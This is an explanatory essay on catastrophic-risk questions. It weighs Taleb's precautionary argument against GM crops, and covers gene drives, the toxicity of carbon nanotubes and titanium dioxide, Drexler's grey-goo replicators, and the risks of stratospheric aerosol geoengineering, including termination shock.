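Resistance has since grown. By 2005, entomologists had documented 3 cases of insect resistance serious enough to weaken a Bt crop's protection, and by 2020 they had documented 26. More than 50 weed species now include populations that survive glyphosate. Seed companies responded with crops that tolerate other weedkillers, among them dicamba, which drifts easily onto neighboring fields. In 2017 dicamba damaged an estimated 3.6 million acres of American soybeans that lacked the tolerance gene, about 4% of the national crop. On the other hand, the US government declared in 2018 that the country's cotton growers had eradicated the pink bollworm by planting Bt cotton and releasing sterile moths.

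Resistant insects and weeds are a costly but limited problem, mostly because farmers lose a means of pest or weed control they had come to rely on. An insect that can eat Bt maize is no more dangerous to people than its ancestors were, and a weed that survives glyphosate has no advantage where nobody sprays the herbicide.

The benefits were also smaller than some advocates claimed. Farmers sprayed less insecticide on Bt maize and cotton, and their fields usually had a greater variety of insects than sprayed fields of conventional crops. Bt crops also protected harvests where pests were severe. But American yields of maize, cotton and soybeans did not rise noticeably faster after the switch to GM varieties. *U.S. National Academy of Science Reaffirms Safety of GMOs for 11th Time* (2016), from the pro-biotechnology think tank ITIF, accepted the committee's safety findings but called its account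 of yields confusing.

### Escaped genes and uniform fields

Genes from GM crops can spread when pollen reaches wild relatives or spilled seed grows beyond the farm. In 2010, ecologists surveying roadsides in North Dakota found that about four-fifths of the escaped canola they tested carried a gene for weedkiller tolerance. A few plants had two such genes, a combination no company sold. Nobody can realistically remove every escaped plant, but the canola has not overrun the countryside. In its 2016 review, the National Academies committee found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems, but stressed that long-term changes are hard to trace. Researchers still disagreed, for example, over whether the weedkiller glyphosate had contributed to the decline of monarch butterflies by killing the milkweed their caterpillars eat.

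Dependence on a few varieties could do more damage. In 1970, 26 years before American farmers began growing GM maize, a fungus destroyed about 15% of the country's maize crop because most of the plants shared a genetic weakness. American farmers have grown a narrower range of crops since 1987, but the committee found no study showing that GM crops were the cause. The data also showed no decline in genetic diversity among the main crop varieties after 1996. Breeders put the same added gene into many local varieties, so plants in two fields can share a Bt gene and differ in thousands of others.

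### The argument from ruin

None of this reassures Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require protection against serious harm before it is proven. Their version applies only to ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, such as a gambler losing their last coin or a species going extinct. They argue in four steps.

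1. Harm that spreads through the whole system and cannot be reversed is ruin. Because it lasts for ever, its cost is infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite cost gives an infinite expected loss, which no benefit can outweigh.
2. A small chance of ruin, taken again and again, approaches certainty.
3. GM crops expose the whole world to such harm. Their genes spread into wild plants and can't be recalled, and ingredients made from GM maize are in a huge range of foods. The harm from a reactor accident stays local.
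4. Society should therefore not grow GM crops until scientists are nearly certain that they are safe, whereas it can decide about small amounts of nuclear power by weighing costs against benefits.

Applied strictly, the rule amounts to a ban, although the paper's abstract asks only for "severe limits". Taleb and colleagues exempt nuclear power only if it is not used in large quantities, and they do not say how many reactors would count as large. Taleb discloses that an American nuclear industry body paid him for lecturing in 2011, after Fukushima.

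### When does repeated risk become certain?

Taleb and colleagues use one in ten thousand as an example of a small risk. By the same formula as for annual risks, the chance of ruin after 10,000 such exposures is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or 63%. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the ten-thousandth exposure is as dangerous as the first. If the chance changes from p₁ to p₂ and so on, the probability of surviving them all is

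(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) …

If no single exposure is certain to be fatal, this product falls to zero only if the chances add up to infinity. They do if the chance stays constant, but not if it halves each time, because 1/10,000 + 1/20,000 + 1/40,000 and so on never exceeds 2/10,000.

| Number of exposures | Chance stays at 1 in 10,000 | Chance is 1 in 10,000 divided by the number of the exposure | Chance halves each time |
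|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.12% | 0.02% |

In the third column, ruin is still certain eventually, because the chance of ruin at each exposure shrinks too slowly for the sum of those chances to stay finite. But the number of exposures needed to reach even a 50% chance of ruin has about 3,000 digits. Over any period that matters to humanity, the conclusion that ruin is certain holds only if the chance at each exposure does not fall towards zero.

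There are reasons to expect the chance of ruin to fall over time. Replanting a harmless variety does not repeat the risk of introducing it, so the number of new traits may matter more than the number of harvests. Developers also drop traits that look dangerous in tests. Taleb and colleagues would reply that nobody understands ecosystems well enough to know the chance, and that greater uncertainty makes ruin more likely. That is a good reason to test new traits carefully and introduce them slowly, but it does not show that the chance stays above some fixed level, and without such a level the certainty of ruin is an assumption.

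Taleb and his collaborators also concede that some risks are "practically of probability zero", since life has survived trillions of natural variations. Without this exception, their rule against risking ruin would forbid almost everything, including a ban on GM crops. If losing more harvests to pests raised the chance of a civilisation-ending war by one in a trillion, the ban would also have an infinite expected loss. In The Philosophers' Magazine, one of the collaborators limits the rule to cases with a viable alternative that does not itself risk ruin. The dispute is then over whether the risk from GM crops is practically zero, like that of natural variations, or high enough for the rule to apply.

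### Are GM crops different from other crops?

Defenders reply that conventional breeding also changes genomes. Crossing two plants reshuffles thousands of genes. Since the 1930s, breeders have also used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, some of which are now in ordinary food crops. The National Academies found that GM crops' differences in composition from conventional plants were mostly small compared with the natural variation among conventional plants.

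Taleb and colleagues answer that traditional breeding works slowly and locally, so a harmful variety dies out before it can spread, whereas genetic engineers can put a fish gene into a tomato and have the result on farms worldwide within years. (Researchers did test such a tomato, but it never went on sale.) This gives some reason to worry about rapid adoption, but conventionally bred crops can spread quickly too, as dwarf wheats did across Asia within a few years in the 1960s. Taleb and colleagues illustrate the danger of uniform crops with the 19th-century potato famine, in which every potato was conventional. If speed and uniformity are the problem, the rule should cover any variety that spreads quickly, however breeders made it.

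A second reply is that escaped crops and their genes can spread only to a limited extent. Maize can barely survive without farmers, and a crop's gene persists in wild plants only where related plants grow close enough to cross with the crop and the gene does them little harm. Potatoes and tomatoes also reached new continents without causing ecological disaster. Taleb and colleagues call this last point a fallacy. They say that farmers had developed those crops gradually, and that surviving several rounds of Russian roulette does not make the next one safe. They are right that past survival is weak evidence against a rare disaster, but this does not answer the point about maize, which rests on biological limits to how harm could spread rather than on past outcomes.

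Finally, doing without GM crops would also cause harm. The best-known example is golden rice, which produces a substance that the body turns into vitamin A, a vitamin that many poor children lack. Taleb and colleagues compare appeals to famine with urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They argue that hunger results mainly from bad policy, citing the United States' use of more than 40% of its maize for fuel, enough grain to feed two-thirds of a billion people. Adding vitamins to other foods can also prevent vitamin A deficiency, and the modest yield gains from GM crops weaken the claim that the world would starve without them. But losing one remedy still does some harm even when others exist, and growers who gave up Bt cotton would probably spray more insecticide.

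### What the harvests can and cannot test

Farmers have grown GM crops on a large scale for about 30 years. If the chance of ruin were 1 in 10,000 each year, the chance of avoiding it for 30 years would be 99.7%. Even if the chance of ruin were 5% a year, the chance of avoiding it for that long would be 21%. Thirty years without ruin therefore cannot alone show that the risk is low enough to ignore. Taleb and colleagues are right to reject the argument that GM crops must be safe because nothing terrible has happened yet.

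We can use experience to test the premise that GM crops spread harm globally. Genes have escaped from the crops, and insects and weeds have evolved resistance in many countries. So far, though, the escaped genes have done little damage, and the resistance has mainly cost farmers money. Irreversible spread leads to ruin only if what spreads is also very harmful.

The most plausible route to a global disaster is a hidden weakness in a trait that most of the world's soybeans share. If those crops all failed at once, food prices would rise sharply and the failure could cause serious hunger. But farmers could replant with conventional seed, and about 70% of maize land was planted with non-GM varieties in 2015. Supplies of non-GM seed have shrunk in the United States and Brazil but have not disappeared, according to the National Academies, so governments would be wise to keep reserves. There is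 no estimate of how often such a failure would occur, so the judgement that it is very unlikely to kill 10 million people, the lower threshold for a global catastrophe, rests on biology and farming practice.

The evidence does not support treating existing GM crops as more dangerous than nuclear power. Chernobyl killed dozens of people outright and may eventually kill thousands, whereas no death has been traced to eating an approved GM crop. Taleb and colleagues are right that the two technologies spread harm differently. But a few rare accidents can account for most of the losses from nuclear power, so the figures needed to weigh its costs and benefits are less settled than their paper suggests.

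### Rules for gene-edited plants

In 2018 the European Union's highest court ruled that plants made with newer editing methods fell under the EU's strict rules for GM organisms. The European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) changed the law, dividing edited plants into two categories. Category 1 plants could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and the new rules treat them much like ordinary plants. For a plant to qualify through small targeted edits, each edit may insert or replace at most 20 nucleotides, though deletions may be of any length. The plant may have at most three changes in the protein-coding part of a gene and at most 20 for each copy of the genome, so bread wheat, which has six copies, may have up to 120.

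Everything else goes into category 2 and still needs a risk assessment and authorisation. So does any plant edited to tolerate a weedkiller or make a known insecticide, however small the change. Nearly all existing GM crops have one or both of these traits, and the law's stated reasons for putting such plants in category 2 include resistant weeds and harm to pollinators. Plants with genes from species they could not cross with remain under the old GM rules.

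According to the European Commission, the regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that category 1 seed must carry a label, that organic farmers may use neither category, and that member states may ban the growing of category 2 plants. England already has a lighter approval system but will give it up under a food-trade agreement with the EU, on 17 October 2029 according to HGF Law's *Precision-Bred Plants* (2026). Morrison's *Has agri-food innovation taken a bullet?* (2026) reports that critics of the deal fear losing a faster and more flexible process.

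American rules depend more on how developers made the plant. In December 2024 a federal court struck down a 2020 reform, and the Department of Agriculture returned to its older rules. Duane Morris' *Milk-Protein Soybeans And Fern-Derived Insect Resistance* (2026) explains that a GM plant can fall under those rules if, for example, its developer took DNA from an organism that harms plants or used one to deliver the new gene. In November 2026 the department invited comments on a soybean that makes cow's milk proteins. Its review covers only harm to other plants, and whether the beans are safe for people with milk allergies is a matter for food regulators.

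Neither approach measures danger directly. Changing one nucleotide can disable a gene, while changing twenty may do nothing. Counting changes is a reasonable way to identify plants that breeders could have produced anyway, but it can't replace testing what a new trait does.

### Gene drives and engineered pathogens

The EU regulation covers only plants, because scientists know less about the effects of editing animals and microorganisms. Some edited animals and microorganisms could spread in ways that no crop does.

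A gene drive is a genetic element that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit it instead of half. Suppose 1% of the relevant chromosomes in a wild population carry a drive that copies itself perfectly and does its carriers no harm. If the animals mate at random, the share after n generations is

1 − 0.99^(2^n).

A gene drive that starts at a frequency of 1% can reach 72% after seven generations and over 99% after nine, while an ordinary gene that gave no advantage would stay at about 1%. Researchers at Imperial College London reported in 2018 that a drive designed to make female mosquitoes sterile had wiped out caged populations. Such a drive might greatly reduce malaria, but one release could alter a species across several countries. A small field trial is therefore much harder to contain than a trial of GM maize, and the argument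 from ruin deserves more serious consideration for gene drives.

The safety record of GM crops gives almost no information about the risk from engineered pathogens, which spread from host to host and may be designed to kill. Assessing that risk requires estimating how easily the pathogen passes between people, how many of those infected would die, and who might release it by accident or on purpose.

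## How dangerous are nanoparticles, and how do they differ from self-replicating nanomachines?

Unlike gene drives and pathogens, nanoparticles do not copy themselves, so the harm they can do depends on how much people make, how much gets into the body and what it does there. The most worrying kind is the carbon nanotube, a cylinder of carbon atoms about a thousand times thinner than a hair. Some forms resemble asbestos fibres. The National Law Review's *RAC Adopts Opinion on Harmonized Classification* lists lithium-ion batteries, textiles, coatings and wind turbine blades among the uses of carbon nanotubes.

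### Why size and shape matter

Dividing a material into smaller pieces exposes more of its surface, where chemical reactions take place. For spheres of diameter d and density ρ, the surface area per gram is

6 / (ρd).

A dose of particles stated by weight can be misleading, because the same weight of smaller particles has a larger surface area and contains more particles. Titanium dioxide, a white pigment, has a density of about 4 grams per cubic centimetre. A gram of it in spheres 1 micrometre (1,000 nanometres) across has a surface area of 1.5 square metres. In spheres 20 nanometres across, the same gram has a surface area of 75 square metres and contains 125,000 times as many particles.

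It is hard to tell whether the damage from nanotubes depends on their surface area or their number. In one mouse experiment reviewed by Ahmed, Naiki-Ito and colleagues (2025), the thinnest of ten types caused the longest-lasting inflammation, but gram for gram, that type had both more surface area and more tubes.

Nanoparticles also get further into the body than coarse dust, most of which is caught by the nose and throat. Many nanoparticles settle in the air sacs deep in the lungs, and a small fraction may pass into the blood and reach other organs.

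Long fibres are harmful because the lungs struggle to clear them. Immune cells called macrophages swallow dust particles and carry them towards the throat, but they can't swallow a stiff fibre longer than themselves. *Involvement of lysosomal proteins in morphology-driven toxicity of (nano)fibers* puts the limit for human macrophages at 10 to 20 micrometres. A macrophage that fails to swallow a fibre releases chemicals that inflame the tissue and attract more immune cells. Years of inflammation can scar the lungs and lead to cancer.

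Some fibres reach the pleura, the thin lining around the lungs. Fluid drains out of it through small pores, but according to *Carbon Nanotubes and Other Engineered Nanoparticles Induced Pathophysiology on Mesothelial Cells*, fibres longer than about 5 micrometres get stuck. Asbestos that lodges there can cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining that usually kills within two years.

A dangerous fibre is therefore thin enough to inhale, too long for a macrophage to swallow and too durable to dissolve. It is also stiff, since macrophages can fold and swallow a flexible fibre, as *Macrophages bend long fibres with flexural rigidity lower than 3 mN·nm2* explains. Stiffness rises with roughly the fourth power of thickness, so a fibre twice as thick is about 16 times harder to bend. Thick nanotubes look like needles, while thin ones curl into tangles.

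### The 2008 mouse study

Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues tested whether nanotubes behave like asbestos in *Carbon nanotubes introduced into the abdominal cavity of mice* (2008). They injected each mouse's abdomen with 50 micrograms of long or short asbestos fibres, long or tangled nanotubes, or carbon black, a soot-like powder without fibres. The abdomen's lining resembles the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, and is easier to reach. They examined the mice after one day and after seven.

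Long nanotubes caused at least as much inflammation and scarring as long asbestos, while short asbestos and tangled nanotubes caused no significant inflammation. *Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium*, a later review by some of the same researchers, takes these results as evidence that length matters for nanotubes as it does for asbestos.

But this was a pilot study, and it ended long before any cancer could develop. The injection also bypassed the lungs. Scaled by body weight, the single dose was equivalent to nearly 0.2 grams in a person. Chemistry World's *Mouse study confirms long straight nanofibres could pose a health risk* reported that nobody yet knew whether workers could be harmed by inhaling nanotubes at typical levels.

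### What later experiments added

In the same year, Japanese researchers injected MWCNT-7, a commercial product made of thick, straight tubes, into mice genetically prone to tumours. According to Ahmed and colleagues, 14 of 16 mice developed mesothelioma, compared with 14 of 18 that received asbestos. Critics objected to the huge dose of 3 milligrams. The researchers repeated the experiment with a thousandth of that amount, and 5 of 20 mice still developed the disease.

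The only two-year inhalation study of nanotubes appeared in 2016. Rats breathed MWCNT-7, a type of multi-walled carbon nanotube, for six hours a day, five days a week. Lung cancer increased in males at 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre and in females at 2, but in neither sex at 0.02. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends a workplace limit of 0.001 milligrams per cubic metre, so the lowest concentration that caused cancer was 200 times the limit.

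None of these rats developed mesothelioma, but that is weak evidence of safety. Maeno, Hojo and colleagues (2026), in *Dose–Response Relationships for Lung Tumor and Pleural Mesothelioma Induction*, point out that no rats developed mesothelioma in 33 of 52 rat studies of inhaled asbestos, which causes it in people. Rats may not live long enough to develop the disease.

Maeno and colleagues therefore gave their rats MWCNT-7 early in life, spraying it into their windpipes once a week for 13 weeks and then observing them for another 91 weeks. Of the 40 rats with about 0.2 milligrams in their lungs, 7 developed lung tumours, compared with 1 of 38 in the control group, and 2 developed mesothelioma. Of the 40 with about 1 milligram, 11 developed mesothelioma. At 0.03 milligrams, no rats developed mesothelioma and lung tumours did not rise significantly. This does not prove that the lowest dose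 is safe, because even if it caused mesothelioma in 1 rat in 20, there would be a 14% chance of finding no cases among the 39 rats given that dose.

Tangled tubes now look more harmful than they did in 2008. They seldom, if ever, cause mesothelioma, but they may cause lung cancer. In a 2022 experiment that Ahmed and colleagues review, 7 of 24 rats given the highest dose of thin double-walled tubes developed lung tumours, compared with 1 of 25 controls.

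In 2014 the WHO's cancer agency classified MWCNT-7, a type of multi-walled carbon nanotube, as possibly carcinogenic to humans and found too little evidence to classify other carbon nanotubes. The EU now goes further and treats multi-walled tubes at least 30 nanometres thick and 5 micrometres long as presumed human carcinogens when inhaled. This classification, which took effect on 1 May 2026 according to the Nanotechnology Industries Association, does not cover thin tangled tubes.

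### Titanium dioxide in food and dust

Far more people encounter titanium dioxide than nanotubes. It whitens paint, paper and toothpaste, and food companies long used it in sweets and icing under the name E171. Fewer than half of the particles in E171 are smaller than 100 nanometres.

In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority decided it could no longer consider E171 safe. The body absorbs very little of it, but absorbed particles can accumulate, and the authority could not rule out that they damage DNA. The EU withdrew approval for E171 in early 2022 and gave food companies six months to stop using it. Nobody had shown that it had made anyone ill. British regulators looked at the same evidence and disagreed, and in 2023 a joint committee of the WHO and the UN's food agency saw no need for a numerical limit on intake.

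The other dispute is about inhaling titanium dioxide dust. According to European Coatings, it began with a French proposal in 2016, which the EU's risk assessment committee supported the next year. In 2019 the European Commission classified titanium dioxide powder as a suspected carcinogen if at least 1% of it was particles of 10 micrometres or less. That limit is 100 times the usual upper size for a nanoparticle, so the rule also covered much ordinary dust. Manufacturers and importers sued over the classification.

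The committee had relied heavily on a 1995 study in which rats inhaled so much titanium dioxide that their macrophages could not clear it. This "lung overload" can cause tumours in rats even when the dust is barely toxic. The case therefore depended on how full the rats' lungs had been. The committee had calculated the volume of dust from the density of single particles, but particles form clumps with gaps inside, so the same weight takes up more space. The rats' lungs may therefore have been more overloaded than the committee thought.

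The EU's General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. In February 2025, an adviser to the higher court recommended reversing that decision, as Mondaq reported. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) nevertheless upheld the annulment on 1 August, as a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) confirmed. The higher court held that the General Court had exceeded the limits of its review, but that the committee had failed to consider all the relevant factors. The Commission could still propose a new classification based on a better analysis. The judgment does not affect the food ban, which rests on a different law and on the risk from swallowing the particles.

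The WHO's cancer agency puts titanium dioxide in the same group as MWCNT-7, but it groups substances by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, not by how potent they are. In the 2016 inhalation study, about 0.15 milligrams of nanotubes in a rat's lungs was enough to cause tumours. Maeno and colleagues cite an inhalation test of titanium dioxide in which the most exposed rats had 12 milligrams in their lungs, 80 times as much.

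### Could nanoparticles become another asbestos?

The worst plausible outcome is that industry adopts some new fibre as widely as it once used asbestos, and the fibre proves as deadly. The WHO estimates that exposure to asbestos at work kills more than 200,000 people a year. Mesothelioma usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure, so although Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, about 2,500 people a year were still dying of the disease there in the 2010s.

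Most of today's asbestos deaths stem from exposure in past decades, and at the peak the world used 4 to 5 million tonnes a year. Comparing that peak with today's annual deaths gives a rough estimate of one death for every 20 tonnes. Ahmed and colleagues put carbon nanotube production at more than 14,400 tonnes in 2022. If nanotubes were as deadly per tonne as asbestos, and people handled them as carelessly, each year's production at that level would eventually kill about 700 people. A year's production on the scale of peak asbestos use would kill about 200,000.

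The estimate could be too low, because a gram of nanotubes can contain far more fibres than a gram of asbestos. But many nanotubes are too short or flexible to act like asbestos, and most end up inside plastics or batteries, whereas builders sprayed asbestos onto ceilings and sawed it by hand. The people most at risk from nanotubes are those who make them, cut materials containing them or dispose of the waste. No study has yet linked nanotubes to cancer in people, though few cases would have had time to appear.

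At its present rate, asbestos kills about 10 million people in 50 years. That would pass the lower threshold for a global catastrophe if we counted half a century of deaths as one event, but it is far below 10% of humanity. A similar fibre could not cause extinction, because victims don't infect anyone else, most fall ill after the age at which people have children, and the amount of fibre stops growing when factories stop making it. The long delay between exposure and illness is still a serious public health problem, because a company could sell a harmful fibre for decades before the deaths showed up in national statistics.

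### Drexler's replicators

Molecular manufacturing raises the possibility of harm that does grow by itself. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined a microscopic machine that builds a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy does the same, the number after t seconds is

2^(t/1,000).

After ten hours there would be about 69 billion machines, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth. Drexler acknowledged that they would run out of raw materials long before then. But he feared that machines that could feed on living things might outcompete bacteria and destroy the biosphere within days, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

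Robert Freitas, another nanotechnology researcher, calculated in 2000 that heat would limit how fast self-replicating nanomachines could spread. Taking living matter apart and rebuilding it uses energy, so fast-spreading replicators would warm their surroundings enough to be detected. If they spread slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere. By his calculation, people would have time to notice the machines, but they might not be able to stop them.

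Chemists also doubted that such machines could work. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that mechanical "fingers" would be too fat and sticky to put single atoms in place. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that the molecular machinery in living cells already builds complex molecules. Smalley answered that this machinery works in water and cannot make materials such as steel. Cells show that molecular replicators are possible in some form, but not that anyone could build one that would consume everything.

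In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturers would have no reason to build free-living replicators. Such a machine would have to find its own raw materials, extract energy from them and carry complete instructions for copying itself. A tabletop factory could get purified chemicals, electricity and instructions from outside. It could still make the parts of another factory, so output could double repeatedly, but it would stop if someone cut off its supplies. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler adds that systems that don't replicate themselves would be simpler and more efficient.

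This is a good answer to the fear of an accident, since a factory that depends on purified chemicals can't survive in a forest. It does not rule out deliberate misuse. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that physics allows runaway replicators, but thought that building one would be difficult and that cheap weapons were a more pressing concern. If a factory could copy itself in a day, there could be more than a thousand in ten days. A government could then produce vast numbers of missiles or drones for little more than the cost of materials and energy, and its rivals might rush to arm or attack first. No such factory exists, so there is no track record for estimating how likely this is.

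### How one word joined two risks

Drexler's book popularized "nanotechnology" as a name for molecular manufacturing, but companies and governments later applied it to fine powders, coatings and small electronic parts. According to Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with Drexler (2015), the word now often refers to largely unrelated work in materials science. Because of the shared name, fears about replicators came to affect how people saw sunscreen and paint.

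In 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, though he later wrote that he had never used the phrase. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. In their 2004 report, the two academies said they saw no sign that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and called for more research on loose nanoparticles and nanotubes. Drexler complained the same year that talk of grey goo had distracted people from serious issues.

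The word "nano" alone could cause alarm. In 2006 about a hundred people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. Early news stories treated this as a nanotechnology accident, but government scientists later found that the spray contained no nanoparticles. In surveys of the probability of catastrophe, "nanotechnology" usually means molecular weapons or replicators rather than nanoparticles.

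## What could go wrong with climate engineering?

Like molecular manufacturing, climate engineering has no track record. But the leading proposal needs little new technology, and scientists already know from volcanoes that the basic physics works.

### Removing carbon and reflecting sunlight

Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air, for example by growing trees or filtering air through chemicals. It deals with the cause of global warming, but slowly, and chemical filtering uses a lot of energy. Some methods could do serious local damage. According to *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013), fertilising the ocean with iron so that plankton absorb more carbon would disrupt marine life and might not lower carbon dioxide at all.

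Reflecting sunlight cools the Earth much faster but leaves the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In stratospheric aerosol injection, high-flying aircraft would release sulphur dioxide, which turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid that scatter some sunlight back into space. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had the same effect naturally. It cooled the planet by about 0.5°C for a few years, according to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*.

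Rain washes sulphur out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but there is no rain in the stratosphere, where particles typically last 12 to 18 months, as Roberts (2026) explains in *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, assume that the share of particles still aloft after t years is

e^(−t).

After a week, 98% of the spray would remain, after a month 92%, and after eight months about half. Aircraft would therefore have to keep spraying for as long as people wanted the cooling. BGR's *Study Shows That Launching Anti-Solar Spray Into Space Might Solve Heat Waves* describes simulations in which holding global warming to about 1.4°C took up to 11 million tons of sulphur dioxide a year. Holding it to about 1.1°C took up to 22 million tons a year, as much as Pinatubo released in a single eruption.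 The larger amount made simulated ocean heatwaves 75% less intense.

The oceans would still become more acidic, because they would keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which forms an acid in water and damages corals and shellfish. Baum and colleagues say the cooling could speed this up, since a cooler planet takes more carbon dioxide out of the air.

### Rain, ozone and dirty air

Sunlight drives the evaporation that supplies rain, so a programme that held temperatures steady while carbon dioxide rose would probably reduce average rainfall, though some places would get more. Tang and Kemp (2021) report in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* that monsoon regions would probably receive less rain under a large programme. The effects depend heavily on where the aircraft spray. Injecting particles only along the equator would cool the tropics too much and the poles too little, and a large temperature difference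 between the hemispheres could cause severe droughts.

The effects on food are uncertain. In some models, yields of maize, wheat and rice are higher because crops get extra carbon dioxide without the extra heat. In others, dimmer sunlight cancels the benefit of cooler weather, or India harvests fewer groundnuts.

Sulphate particles also speed up the chemical reactions that destroy ozone, so more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. The particles eventually sink into the air people breathe. Geo News' *Scientists warn of new risks linked to plan to dim the Sun* (2026) reports that Rutgers University researchers warn airline passengers could breathe hazardous levels of toxic chemicals. These harms grow with the amount sprayed, which is hard to predict because, according to Roberts, scientists still disagree by a factor of two on basic aerosol physics.

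Tang and Kemp define a global catastrophe as the loss of 10 to 25% of the world's population together with the disruption of vital global systems. They found no known way for the direct environmental effects of climate engineering to cause one, but thought scientists understood ecosystems too poorly to rule it out.

### Who would set the temperature?

Parker and Irvine put the cost of a very large programme at $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run, using the highest estimates available. Many governments could afford that. Baum and colleagues suggest that a sinking island state might act alone, perhaps with a billionaire's money.

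A lone actor would have trouble sustaining climate engineering. Substantial cooling would take hundreds of aircraft, flying for decades in full view of governments that could ground them. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports research finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature.

A dispute between powerful states is more plausible. Countries in South Asia and Africa might want to cool the planet while Russia preferred it warmer for its farms and Arctic shipping. If each state could spray as much as it liked, the one that wanted the most cooling would set the temperature for everyone. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that governments and companies increasingly treat the technology as a way to gain a strategic edge. Tang and Kemp think it would make a poor weapon because nobody could aim it precisely,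 but they consider it a plausible cause of conflict.

States could also fight over harm that the programme did not cause. A drought that hits a country once every 20 years on average has a 40% chance of occurring during the first ten years of spraying, even if the spraying makes no difference. Scientists could at best estimate how much the programme had changed the odds, and an angry government might not accept their estimate.

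### What happens if the spraying stops

Termination shock would happen in three steps.

1. While the programme runs, people go on emitting carbon dioxide. The gap widens between the actual temperature and the temperature the Earth would have without the programme.
2. The spraying stops, and the particles thin out over the following year or so.
3. The hidden warming returns. After a sudden change in the energy reaching the Earth, about a quarter of the eventual temperature change happens within a year, half within ten years and three quarters within a century.

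Parker and Irvine work out how much cooling would be dangerous to lose. They treat warming of 0.2°C a decade as tolerable because it is the fastest rate expected if countries cut emissions sharply. Since half of the warming a programme offsets would return in the first decade after it stopped, a programme offsetting 0.4°C or less could stop overnight without warming exceeding that rate. A larger programme could also stop safely, but only if it were phased out gradually.

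| Warming hidden by the programme | Extra warming in the first decade after a sudden stop | Time needed to stop at 0.2°C a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4°C | 0.2°C | 20 years |
| 1°C | 0.5°C | 50 years |
| 2°C | 1°C | 100 years |
| 4°C | 2°C | 200 years |

Warming from new emissions would add to these figures. Baum and colleagues cite simulations in which temperatures rise by about 2°C a decade after a halt, ten times the current rate. By Parker and Irvine's rule, the programme would have to be masking nearly 4°C of warming for that to happen. Many modellers assume very large programmes that stop suddenly and permanently, because this produces the clearest signal, but a government might never build one so big.

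Rapid warming is worse than slow warming of the same size, because forests, farmers and cities have less time to adapt. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* lists the collapse of Atlantic Ocean currents and the release of carbon from thawing permafrost among the possible results.

A mild version of this may already be happening. Roberts notes that sulphur pollution from burning fossil fuels has masked about 0.5°C of warming, which will appear as countries clean up their air.

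### The double catastrophe

A government that knew all this would have a strong reason to keep spraying, so Baum and colleagues asked what could force it to stop. In their scenario, many countries run a large programme together until a pandemic or nuclear war leaves them unable to continue. The disaster would have to be enormous. Neither the Second World War nor the First World War and the 1918 influenza combined would have been enough, because countries such as the United States kept their industry.

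Suppose a pandemic kills a large share of humanity and ends long-distance trade. The survivors live in farming regions and, as fuel and fertiliser run out, go back to farming by hand. People lived that way for most of history, so they would probably manage if the climate stayed the same. But the particles are falling out of the stratosphere, and the temperature is rising by several degrees a decade. Farmers can survive a bad summer on food stored from a good one, but such fast change is harder to deal with because the right crop for a region may change every few years, the scientists who could predict it are gone, and nobody can deliver the new seed.

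Smoke from burning cities in a nuclear war could block the sun and further chill a planet already cooled by sulphate. Temperatures would then climb steeply as the smoke and the sulphate cleared.

Baum and colleagues could not rule out human extinction. They call their account exploratory, give no probability, and say that almost nothing is known about how survivors of a collapse would cope with rapid warming. Their scenario shows how climate engineering could contribute to extinction, which no one has shown for a reactor accident, but it doesn't show that extinction is likely.

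### Could someone else restart it?

Parker and Irvine accept the physics behind termination shock but think the shock is much less likely than most writers assume. They argue first that particles stay up for months and the oceans warm slowly, so temperatures would hardly change if anyone resumed full spraying within a few months. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* puts the time available at a year or two.

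To stop the spraying, terrorists would have to destroy hundreds of aircraft at many airfields, and then prevent every other capable country from launching its spares. An economic collapse would have to be worse than any in modern history to stop it. Even if spraying cost $50 billion a year, the economies of the 20 richest countries would have to shrink by more than 90% before that equalled 1% of their combined income. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%.

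Politicians might also choose to stop spraying, but Parker and Irvine expect that most opponents would prefer to end it gradually, just as opponents of a nuclear plant don't usually want it to melt down. Those who insisted on stopping at once would have to prevent every other country able to spray from doing so. Parker and Irvine admit that this is troubling, since poor countries harmed by the programme might be unable to end it.

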